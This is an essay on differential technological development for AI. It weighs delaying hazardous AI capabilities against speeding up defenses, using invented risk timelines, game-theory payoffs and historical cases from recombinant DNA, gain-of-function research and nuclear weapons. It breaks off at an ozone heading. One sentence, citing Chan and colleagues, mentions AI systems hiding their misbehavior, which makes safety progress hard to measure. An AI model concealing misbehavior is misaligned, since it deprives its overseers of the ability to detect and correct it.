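# Slowing dangerous AI versus speeding up protective technology

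## What does it mean to change the order in which technologies arrive?

Differential technological development is a strategy for making new technology less dangerous by changing the order in which it arrives. It means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. In artificial intelligence (AI), the danger comes from hazardous capabilities, which are things an AI system can do, or help people do, that could cause large-scale harm. Examples include breaking into the computers that run a power grid and guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Protective technology is anything that makes such harm less likely or less severe, including methods for keeping AI systems under control, software that finds and repairs security holes, and vaccines. Delaying dangerous technology and speeding up protective technology are separate jobs, done mostly by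 different people, and someone can think one is worthwhile and the other a waste of time.

People care about the order in which technologies arrive mostly because they suspect that dangerous ones cannot be prevented forever. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) claims that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this the technological completion conjecture. "Capabilities" is meant broadly, so it includes flight but not a particular aircraft. Nobody will ever build every possible machine, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks this doesn't matter. He asks whether an advanced civilization could get a capability if somebody in it wanted to.

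Bostrom argues that withholding resources from a line of research only delays it. Tools and general understanding keep improving until the neglected work takes very little effort, or people reach the same result another way. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and Sandberg notes that most of it existed by 1991. The conjecture applies only if research continues somewhere. Even then it could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people try, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. The general tendency can be plausible even if there are exceptions.

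When a policymaker wants to cut funding for a field because of what might grow out of it, scientists often reply that somebody will do the work regardless. Bostrom discusses this objection in a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum explainer *Differential technological development*. He remarks that almost nobody raises it when the proposal is to *increase* funding, although it would apply there just as well. He answers that even if a technology is bound to come, its effects depend on when it comes, who develops it and in what circumstances, and funders and regulators can influence all of that.

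Bostrom (2002) proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks*, defining it as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. People disagree about whether anyone who accepts this must also want AI slowed down. Bostrom's 2019 version replaces "implementation" with "development". Under the older wording, a dangerous technology that already exists in one laboratory can still be delayed by slowing its spread, and a vaccine that no clinic stocks has not yet arrived. His example was nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom and might copy themselves. He wanted working defenses in place before offensive capabilities reached many independent powers, since a secret that many people hold is extremely hard to contain.

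*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) includes several kinds of protective technology. Defensive technologies include vaccines. Substitutes, such as low-emission power sources, do the same job as a dangerous technology without the danger. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less harmful, and Sandberg's example is equipment that captures carbon from a fossil-fuel power plant.

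It is hard to decide which technologies are protective. *Existential Risks* lists superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, among the technologies worth hastening. Bostrom thought that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that getting it early would shorten the time between the first dangerous nanomachines and the defenses against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this "not obvious at all", since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would make matters worse. He suspects that few people today would class work on it as protective. Even missile defense can be hard to classify, since critics of Ronald Reagan's proposed system feared that it would make an American first strike more likely. Nielsen has no complete solution, but he suggests that people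 regularly re-evaluate such classifications and get independent views from different sources.

### When everything arrives in the end

Suppose a pathogen and the vaccine against it are both certain to arrive. If the vaccine comes first, the first cases appear in a largely immune population, and health workers contain the outbreak. If the pathogen comes first, it spreads through people who have no protection, and the vaccine comes too late for those who have died. Some decades later, laboratories in both worlds know the same things and the completion conjecture holds in both, but the world where the pathogen came first has had a catastrophe.

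The order in which technologies arrive is partly accidental. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and he thinks the opposite order would have prevented the massive pandemics of the New World. Records of smallpox inoculation in China go back to 1549, and possibly centuries further, so that order was not hopelessly out of reach. More recently, mRNA vaccines would have saved many lives if they had been available before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP attributes part of the delay, during which the scientists Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman worked in relative obscurity, to structural frictions. Removing such frictions could make a technology arrive sooner.

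Other technologies can only arrive in one order. A telescope needs clear glass, so no amount of funding for astronomy could have produced one first. Similarly, some defenses against AI may need fairly advanced AI.

### One hazard, one defense

The arrival gap is the time between the arrival of a hazard and the working deployment of the defense against it. If a hazardous capability arrives in 12 months and the defense in 36, the gap is 24 months, during which people can do the harm and nobody has a working defense.

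The danger of a 24-month exposure depends on the risk in each month. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, treats hazard as the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given month if it has not happened already. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the probability of a catastrophe within a year is about 11 percent. The last column below uses the same formula, 1 − e^(−0.01 × months). The dates and the 1 percent are invented for illustration.

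| | Hazard arrives | Defense arrives | Arrival gap | Chance of catastrophe in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | month 12 | month 36 | 24 months | 21% |
| The defense comes sooner | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months | 6% |
| The hazard comes later | month 36 | month 36 | none | none |
| Both dates move | month 24 | month 24 | none | none |

Delaying the hazard by a month and speeding up the defense by a month shrink the gap equally, but they require different things. Closing the gap only by speeding up the defense means finishing in 12 months a defense that would have taken 36, including any testing and installation it needs. Closing it only by delay means that everyone who could have built the hazard in month 12 waits two more years. Doing a year of each may be easier than either extreme, because the first months of speedup or delay are presumably easier to achieve than the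 last.

The table also leaves out any effect the two dates have on each other. If the slowdown that pushes the hazard to month 36 also delays the defense to month 48, a 12-month gap opens again. The monthly danger may change over time too. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology, allows for harms that are harder to mitigate once the technology is in wide use. In that case, a hazard that spreads before the defense is ready delays the defense further. Some hazards may never have an adequate defense. The second column would then have no date, and people could only hold the hazard back or limit the damage.

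### AI terms

Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a company feeds it very large amounts of data and adjusts the numbers inside it until it performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer customers' requests, is called inference. The frontier means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them.

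Gan divides a frontier company's compute among serving customers, capability research, which produces stronger models, and safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. All three draw on the same chips, so using more compute for one leaves less for the others. In Gan's scenario, a company at full speed puts half of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research, and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers. These figures are inputs to a model, not measurements of any real company. Pacing means moving the frontier more slowly than is possible, anywhere from a partial limit to a full pause.

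*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into having ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results, and finds that AI systems already help with some of this, especially writing code. If they become good enough at it, better systems could find the improvements that lead to still better systems. Faster research would bring forward both dangerous AI and protective technology, but nobody knows by how much each. Protective technology could gain more. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that developing AI that forecasts how and when attackers might strike could be easier to automate than developing AI that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But they also point out that automated researchers may make less progress on safety than on capability, because safety is harder to measure, especially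 if a system hides its misbehavior.

The figures that Chan and colleagues gathered in March 2026 give a minimum for how far AI had come by late that year. AI generated half of the new code at Google. The most advanced model they cite could complete programming tasks that take human experts an hour and ten minutes, succeeding four times out of five. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had written that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected an automated AI researcher by 2028. Chan and colleagues warn that good test scores do not translate directly into faster work, and that the tests mostly cover software engineering and provide little evidence of AI's ability to choose what to research. In November 2026, Gan was analyzing a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which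 the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race and would pause AI development in 2035, at the level of top human experts. In that plan, at least, the most dangerous systems were still some years away.

### What the comparison has to settle

Delaying a dangerous technology and speeding up a protective one can produce the same gap between their arrival dates, but one may be more feasible than the other. In 2002, Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and exceedingly hard to make a ban watertight if the technology needs no rare materials or large industrial plants. Nielsen answers that imperfect barriers can still be worth having, just as he is glad to have locks on his house even though they would not stop a determined burglar. The historical record offers some support for both views. Speeding up protection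 is also difficult, because someone must foresee which protection the world will need and be in a position to make it arrive sooner. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both approaches are sometimes viable, an encouraging but not very specific conclusion.

*Coordination cost* is the difficulty of getting the necessary parties to agree and checking that they comply. It depends on what one actor can achieve alone. If the company closest to a hazardous capability would reach it in month 12 but holds back for two years, and a competitor reaches it in month 14, the hazard is delayed by only two months. A company that finishes a defense early does not need its competitors to hold back, but it does need hospitals or network operators to adopt the defense, and they can be slow.

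*Politics* is a separate matter from feasibility, because voters or industries may reject a measure that could be carried out. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk, suggests that advancing protective work will usually meet less resistance than shutting things down or restricting knowledge, since people generally like technology, funding and access to knowledge. The post presents this as tentative and acknowledges that the question needs more evidence.

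The remaining test is *capability spillover*, the extent to which work meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable or brings stronger models sooner. Suppose the research that moves the defense in the timeline from month 36 to month 18 also moves the hazard from month 12 to month 8. The gap is then 10 months, which is worse than the 6 in the table but still far better than the original 24. If the same research had moved the defense only to month 34, the gap would have grown to 26 months, and the world would have been safer without the research.

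## Does the case for defenses first justify slowing AI, or only speeding up safety?

The case for getting defenses first is short enough to write out in full:

1. A hazardous capability and the defense against it will both arrive eventually.
2. The harm will be smaller if the defense arrives first, or at least soon after the hazard.
3. People can change when one arrives relative to the other.
4. So people should make the defense arrive earlier relative to the hazard.

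The conclusion is about the difference between two dates, and it leaves open which date to move. Someone could accept all four statements and only want to fund vaccines, or only want to stop experiments on dangerous viruses. The word "should" also assumes that the benefits of the change outweigh its drawbacks, and the drawbacks of funding vaccines are very different from those of stopping experiments. Getting from statement 4 to "slow AI down" or "speed up safety" requires extra premises, and most of the disagreement is about those.

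Statement 1 favors speeding up a little. If the hazard is inevitable, someone eventually has to build the defense, and a vaccine is useful whenever the pathogen arrives. Delaying the pathogen by two years gives people two years without it and time to prepare, but if they do nothing with that time, they face the same outbreak later. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore needs a plan for using it. Still, the vaccine could come too late however much money people spend on it, so statement 1 doesn't show that speeding up is enough.

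### Where the main proponents stand

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wanted to speed up defenses and slow specific dangerous technologies. In biology, he wanted faster research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and a delay to biological weapons and the means of spreading them, but he did not ask for the whole field to slow down. He called developments that help offense and defense equally "neutral" for security, except in countries "we identify as responsible", whose progress he thought would increase their lead over potential enemies. If he is right, slowing a whole field makes people safer only when the field helps attackers more than defenders, or when less responsible countries are ahead in it.

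Sandbrink and his co-authors also include both slowing and speeding up. In the original abstract of their 2022 paper, they suggested that it may help to "delay" technologies that increase risk, and in the version revised in December 2023 they wrote "delay or halt". But they present the approach as a way of coming up with options, which decision-makers then have to weigh against everything else they care about, so the paper gives a reason to consider slowing but not to choose it.

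Other writers favor speeding up protective technology, for two different reasons. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in his book *The Precipice* that it may be too difficult to prevent people from developing a risky technology, but possible to speed up protective technology relative to it. If slowing turned out to be feasible, Ord's reason would no longer count against it. Some advocates of technological progress object to slowing because they think most risky technologies are also extremely valuable, so people should want to have them safely rather than prevent them. Evidence that slowing is feasible shouldn't change these advocates' minds, but evidence that the harm would be too large or too permanent to repair afterwards might.

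Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, favors speeding up defensive technology but would keep the means of slowing AI in reserve. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that delaying technology does great harm, but that AI is different and deserves unique care. He calls his approach d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". According to the magazine Big Think, he would first make the users, deployers and developers of AI systems legally liable for the harm those systems cause. If that proved insufficient, he would want the world to be capable of a "soft pause", which would cut the available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical time. One way to enforce it would be to build chips that need weekly authorization from several international bodies.

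Nielsen thinks that putting defenses first already commits a society to some slowing. He writes that a society that prioritizes protective technology must prioritize AI alignment, which is the work of making AI systems act on human values and interests, and must "slow down or pause capabilities that hurt AI alignment". Some of this slowing can come from moving staff. If a company moves a hundred engineers from capability research to safety research, its capability research slows down without any new law. But a foundation that hires biologists to develop a vaccine doesn't take resources from any AI project. Speeding up protection can therefore involve slowing in the weak sense of spending less on capability. Stopping other people from spending their own money on capability is a much bigger step and needs the most argument.

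### What slowing needs

Slowing a dangerous technology is an option only if somebody is able to do it. Bostrom's main worry about limiting nanotechnology was leaks, since a single breach could be terminal if the machines copy themselves in the wild. Most hazards are not that unforgiving, and because the argument is about when technologies arrive, a leaky limit can still help if it delays the hazard enough. Bostrom also thought commercial potential would make prevention practically impossible, but Nielsen argues that this potential is not fixed by the technology. Opponents of nuclear power never stopped it entirely, but Nielsen finds it plausible that they raised the cost of certain kinds of nuclear technology so much that nobody developed them. He also mentions ASML, which has a de facto monopoly on the equipment that prints the most advanced chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML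 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen guesses that copying its machines could take well over a decade. The chips that train frontier models are made with such equipment, so AI depends more on a few suppliers than Bostrom's nanotechnology would have.

*The risk avoided has to be worth more than the benefits people give up.* Convergence Analysis gives the example of a technology that is very slightly risky and would greatly improve people's lives. Slowing it would lower the risk and still be a mistake. The timeline in the previous section, where the hazard arrives in month 12 and the defense in month 36, allows a rough calculation. Suppose that the hazard and the benefits come from the same AI system, so a 24-month delay postpones both. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, the delay avoids a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. That is worth 24 months of lost benefits only if the catastrophe is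 at least as bad as losing about nine years of them. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would presumably be that bad, and a wave of online fraud would not. If the monthly hazard were only 0.1 percent, the catastrophe would have to be as bad as losing about 84 years of benefits. These numbers are invented, like the timeline, but they show that two people who agree about the order of technologies may disagree about slowing simply because one thinks the monthly risk is ten times lower.

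Slowing a dangerous technology also sacrifices its benefits unless someone can separate the two. Sometimes this is easy. Few people would object to stopping a laboratory from making a deadly virus more transmissible. It is harder with AI. Big Think gives the example of RFdiffusion, an AI protein-design tool that speeds up vaccine development and could also speed up the development of pathogens. Slowing it would delay both. Sandberg says that reordering technologies is less likely to work for general-purpose ones, because their effects are unpredictable and mix good with bad. Yet he finds the case for working on AI alignment "very clear". I think both can be true, because people often disagree about whether a technology is good or bad overall but, as he notes, disagree less about what would make it safer.

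*Somebody needs the right to impose it.* Bostrom expected that some countries would refuse to sign any agreement, and that bargaining might make it infeasible to buy them all off even if everybody would gain from a deal. He was willing to accept force in an extreme case, arguing that a country endangers everyone else when it pushes ahead with a sufficiently dangerous technology without adequate regulation, and that this counts as aggression even if the country has attacked nobody. But someone has to decide which technologies are that dangerous before anything has gone wrong. Big Think warns that precaution can concentrate power in whoever defines serious harm, and cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, down from 73 percent in 1958. Low trust makes a government's right to limit AI harder to defend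 to the people who would have to obey, though it doesn't prove that the government lacks that right.

### What speeding up needs

The premises for speeding up safety are easier to satisfy, but they can also fail, because it has to be possible to build the defense in time. Sandberg takes three conditions from earlier work on when technology can fix a social problem: the fix should act directly on the cause, people should be able to agree on whether it works, and researchers should be improving a technical core that already exists. Encryption that resists quantum computers does well on all three. Fully developed quantum computers would break nearly all current encryption, but researchers know this years ahead and can replace the vulnerable methods. Alignment does less well because safety is so hard to measure.

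The strategy also works only if extra money and talent make the defense arrive sooner. Nielsen suggests that they often can, because markets leave some kinds of safety short of both. Markets do encourage safety when customers bear the danger and can see it. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, the aircraft never really recovered commercially, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Companies have much less reason to pay for safety when the harm falls on strangers, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. If nobody is paying for a defense, the first few million dollars may buy a lot of progress. Sandberg similarly expects the best results from neglected or simple technologies, and remarks that being unglamorous is often a good sign.

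Finally, the spillover from safety work into capabilities has to be small enough that the hazard moves forward by less than the defense does. AI companies often say they have to build stronger systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen thinks they are right about aligning their own systems, but he expects the result to be destabilizing because it would also lead to much more capable unaligned systems.

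Speeding up protective technology is less vulnerable to mistakes than slowing dangerous technology, because restraint requires every actor to judge correctly, while a defense may need only one willing funder. If nineteen of twenty laboratories rightly decide against a dangerous experiment, the twentieth still runs it, but if nineteen of twenty foundations wrongly decline to fund a vaccine, the twentieth still funds it. Sandberg uses this difference, which comes from work on what he and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse, to argue for the protective half of the strategy.

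That freedom is less comforting when the supposed defense is itself dangerous. *Existential Risks* includes surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told Big Think that he doesn't find the "defensive" label coherent, and asked, "Defensive of who, from what?" Nielsen also points out that answering technology with more technology moves power toward the people who understand and build it. These objections don't count much against vaccines or better encryption, but they do mean that a funder who chooses to speed something up still has to consider whether doing so is legitimate.

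### Slowing everything at once

Many proposals would slow AI in general, not just the hazard, and so would delay defenses that come from the same research. If everything in the timeline runs at half speed, the hazard arrives in month 24 and the defense in month 72, which doubles the gap from 24 months to 48. If the monthly chance of a catastrophe stays at 1 percent, the chance of one during the gap rises from 21 percent to 38 percent.

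Slowing everything to half speed would not change whether the dangerous technology or the defense arrives first, because both would take twice as long. Running everything at double speed would cut the gap between them to 12 months and the chance of a catastrophe to 11 percent. Bostrom's old argument for getting superintelligence early had this form. The calculation assumes that the danger builds up month by month. If slower progress also meant that half as many people got hold of the hazardous capability each month, the monthly danger might fall to 0.5 percent. But 48 months at that rate carry the same 21 percent risk as before, so the slowdown still would not make anyone safer.

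Unlike a slowdown, a pause adds the same number of months to both dates. If all AI work stopped for a year, the hazard would arrive in month 24 and the defense in month 48, and the gap would still be 24 months. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) examines a similar shift, though in the other direction, with all progress moved forward by a year. If humanity's end comes on a fixed date, such as from an asteroid impact, people swap a year at today's quality of life for an extra year at the final, presumably higher quality. If progress itself causes the end, such as through a fatal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year at about today's quality of life. In reverse, delaying all progress by a year would give people one more year before the fatal invention, but they would be no better prepared for it. Ord says he isn't arguing that progress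 is bad. He thinks that advancing some kinds of progress relative to others could greatly change how long humanity lasts, whereas a uniform shift of a year moves the end by a year at most.

A good case for slowing technology in general has to show that something protective doesn't slow down with it. Brian Tomasik makes such a case in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were about to build general AI. Their institutions and beliefs would have improved quickly too, but he thinks they would have missed centuries of accumulated wisdom and made worse decisions. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. He recognizes that economic growth can itself make people wiser, so the question is whether they gain more wisdom per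 unit of growth when growth is slow than when it is fast.

Tomasik has doubts about slowing down, because conditions today are fairly good and could get worse during the wait. A cold war could slow the economy while speeding up military research, and faster growth might encourage trade and cooperation. He considers the overall effect of economic growth unclear. He is more confident that technology as a whole moves too fast, except for technologies like the Internet that spread understanding. He also warns that if the people racing for breakthroughs kept their pace while everyone else stopped to reflect, careful people would have less influence over what happens.

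His argument applies to any defense that takes a fixed number of months no matter how fast AI advances. Legislatures need time to pass laws, hospitals to train staff, and network operators to install repairs. Suppose that at full speed the defense takes 36 months, starting with research that slows down when AI does and ending with work that takes the same time regardless. The table shows how the original 24-month gap changes when AI research runs at half speed and the hazard arrives in month 24.

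| Research in the defense | Calendar-time work | Defense arrives at half speed | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | none | month 72 | 48 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | month 60 | 36 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | month 48 | 24 months |
| 6 months | 30 months | month 42 | 18 months |
| none | 36 months | month 36 | 12 months |

Slowing everything leaves the gap unchanged when the defense needs 12 months of research, the same as the hazard. It narrows the gap when the defense needs less research than that and widens it when the defense needs more. General slowing therefore suits hazards for which people already know the remedy and need time to install it. It does badly when the defense is itself a hard research problem that needs advanced AI.

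A slowdown can also help if people move the freed resources into defense. Gan's illustrative company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. If it cut capability research in half and gave the savings to safety, safety research would have 30 percent, six times its original share. The research would not go six times faster, since researchers also need ideas and time. But if the extra compute only doubled its speed, and halving the compute for capability research doubled the time to the hazard, the defense would arrive in month 18 and the hazard in month 24. If the company instead used the freed compute to serve more customers, the slowdown would not speed up the defense. The argument for slowing therefore depends heavily on how the freed compute is used, and a rule that only limits capability research doesn't determine that.

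### When the argument does justify slowing

The argument for defenses first supports slowing AI when four conditions hold together:

- The defense would otherwise arrive after the hazard, and no affordable effort to speed it up would close the gap.
- The slowdown delays the hazard by more months than it delays the defense.
- The harm it prevents is greater than the benefits people lose, including any protection that the delayed technology would have given them against other dangers.
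- Enough of the people who could build the hazard obey the limit, and whoever imposes it has the authority to do so.

Bostrom's extreme case in *Existential Risks* is set up to satisfy the first three. A leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a large range of structures atom by atom. Experts can already predict that destructive self-copying machines will be much easier to make than a reliable defense against them. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom concludes that the only option is to stop the technology from spreading until countermeasures are in place. He would limit the uses of assemblers and monitor them closely, but not necessarily ban them, so work on the defense could presumably continue. Countries that refused to join would face persuasion, then pressure and, as a last resort, the minimum necessary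 force. The weak point is that experts have to be confident that the defense will be harder than the attack before anyone has built either.

With AI, people know less about when the danger and the defense will arrive. Sandberg thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a method of making it safe. He also thinks developing such methods is the most plausible way to avoid the risk, given how badly people want AI. Those views fit together as long as safety research finishes in time. If it looked like finishing late, his expectation of disaster would become a reason to slow AI down, even though people's desire for AI would make that harder. Someone who wants only to speed up safety is betting that researchers can finish in time without a slowdown, and should be able to say what evidence would show that they can't.

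Even when all four conditions hold, the argument justifies slowing only for as long as the gap lasts. Bostrom's limits on assemblers end once the countermeasures work. A permanent ban needs a different argument, since this one assumes the technology will arrive eventually.

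## Have people managed to slow a dangerous technology or hurry a defense before?

People argued about whether anyone can hold a technology back long before they worried about AI. In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) worried about the arrival gap in nuclear weapons. He feared that even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. But he called it a "pseudosolution" to inhibit whichever technologies looked most harmful.

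Von Neumann's reason was that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, and he pointed to attempts to keep military science apart from open science, which had succeeded for perhaps half a decade. He expected any division of a technical field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years. A ban also rewards whoever breaks it, so it would have to hold worldwide. He thought an authority able to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. His most important objection was that forbidding invention went against the whole spirit of the industrial age, and he thought people would accept it only after the disasters had happened.

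Five years is a long time if a defense is on its way. In the invented timeline, a two-year delay was enough to close the gap. Von Neumann accepted that a few years could matter for military secrets, but he assumed that any separation of useful from harmful technology would have to last. The economist Matt Clancy argues, however, in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) that if AI may soon transform society, several years of differential development could be quite valuable. Von Neumann was also too sure that people use whatever they can build. In 1955 he expected people to deliberately alter the climate within a few decades, on a scale then hard to imagine, but seventy years later nobody has tried anything of that size.

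### Grace's case that restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that people hold back out of concern for safety or ethics, including climate engineering, nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. She was writing to people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity but had dismissed slowing it as hopeless. They had spent some fifteen years on the enormous task of designing a safe superhuman AI, and she saw no reason to hold slowing AI to a stricter standard of realism. She tentatively supports slowing AI and firmly supports thinking about it.

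Her best examples are human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. Many countries barely pursue either, though they have never signed a common agreement and a country might gain an advantage by going ahead. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Other examples on her list are less encouraging. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban shows how easily a society can slow something down, but in this case it slowed a defense.

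Grace also answers the objection that rivals will simply race ahead. In her simplest model, two sides each choose whether to build AI. Building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both sides lose ten units. With that chance at 50 percent, one side can expect these results:

| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
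|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 0 | −10 |
| This side builds | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can be stable, unlike in an ordinary arms race. With the same payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the other side does if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and the worse choice if it is above 90 percent. Grace made these numbers up, and she notes that extinction is much more than ten times as bad as the cost of building AI. If disaster meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of ten, building alone would become the worse choice at a chance of about 1 percent. The 90 percent figure would not change, because in this model one builder already exposes everyone to the full danger and a second adds nothing. So fear of disaster can make a deal attractive while doing little to persuade a side that expects the other to build anyway.

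That changes if safety work by one side also protects the other. In a more detailed model, Grace supposes that a rival puts everything into speed, that unaligned AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom, and that half of one side's safety work carries over to the rival. The first side's best choice is then to put everything into safety and lose the race. She says the models probably aren't very good, and that she means only to show that the answer is not obvious.

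She also answers people who say that slowing AI only postpones death by a few years. She argues that each year gives eight billion people another year to improve the situation, and that politics and public opinion can shift fast, as they did in February 2020. Others doubt that anyone could persuade the whole world. She suggests that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories might produce a decent slowdown, though she admits to having little evidence. Still others expect regulators to write ignorant rules, and she replies that ignorant rules slow things down every day. This is true, but a clumsy rule can delay the defense as much as the hazard, or more, so her reply is only reassuring for someone who wants to slow everything.

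### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumor virus into a human gut bacterium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) describes how an instructor on a summer course heard about the plan and urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to end it. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment. By July 1974 Berg was leading a group of scientists who publicly asked colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. One kind gave bacteria a drug resistance they did not already have, and the other linked animal virus genes to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria.

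The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and let most of the work resume on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, a regulatory overview). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published guidelines in July 1976. European biologists had their own advisory committee from 1975, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, so American scientists had less reason to fear that Europe would carry on without limits.

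Scientists used those few months to agree on a defense. Laboratories would use physical barriers and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. Agreement was easier because the group was small and the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses.

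Commercial interests strained the rules almost at once. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter asking for restraint. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach on February 4 but kept working with the material for weeks before somebody destroyed it. The public learned of the breach after a rumor reached a reporter. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded laboratories, and Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technique during the commercial race. No recombinant organism has caused an outbreak, so nobody can tell whether the pause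 prevented one.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In this dispute, gain-of-function research means experiments that make a virus more harmful or contagious, often to learn how natural viruses might evolve. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, announced that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year, starting in January 2012. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to pause as well.

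The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department introduced a special review for proposals of this kind. The pause had initially halted 21 projects, but over the three years the NIH made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of this work was meant to produce infected animals for testing vaccines and drugs, so officials had found dangerous and protective research in the same grant applications.

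The government could easily check compliance because it was paying for the work. It could only ask private laboratories to comply, and it had no authority over scientists abroad except those it funded. A Chinese team had published experiments with hybrid flu viruses in 2013. The pause delayed a small number of experiments by up to three years, in a field with few commercial rivals, and left a review process in place. It did not settle the matter, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

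### Nuclear weapons

The earliest attempt to slow the atomic bomb was secrecy. Around 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged for journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany. Grace writes that scientists could send a paper to a journal to show they had made a discovery first, and ask the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Secrecy did not last long against a determined rival with spies. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, within von Neumann's half decade.

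Limiting the number of countries with the bomb went much better. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and today nine countries have them. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. The treaty doesn't account for all of the difference, since some countries never wanted the bomb and others relied on an ally's. Still, restraint has lasted more than half a century, far longer than the ten years von Neumann allowed.

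Much of this is because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large, expensive plants to make, and suppliers can refuse to sell the equipment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure how much material a declared plant holds, but they can miss what a country hides. Iraq, a member of the treaty, concealed a weapons program until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Clancy cites an argument by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programs, that the main obstacle to biological weapons has been research skill, not access to materials. Clancy expects AI to lower that obstacle.

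The nuclear case is a limited precedent for pacing AI because the limits applied mainly to countries that did not yet have the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union kept developing their weapons, and both had tested hydrogen bombs by 1955. An American plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed. No country has since developed a defense that can reliably stop a large missile attack. Slowing the spread of nuclear weapons has still been worthwhile, but without such a defense, countries have to keep doing it indefinitely.

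### Ozone-depleting chemicals

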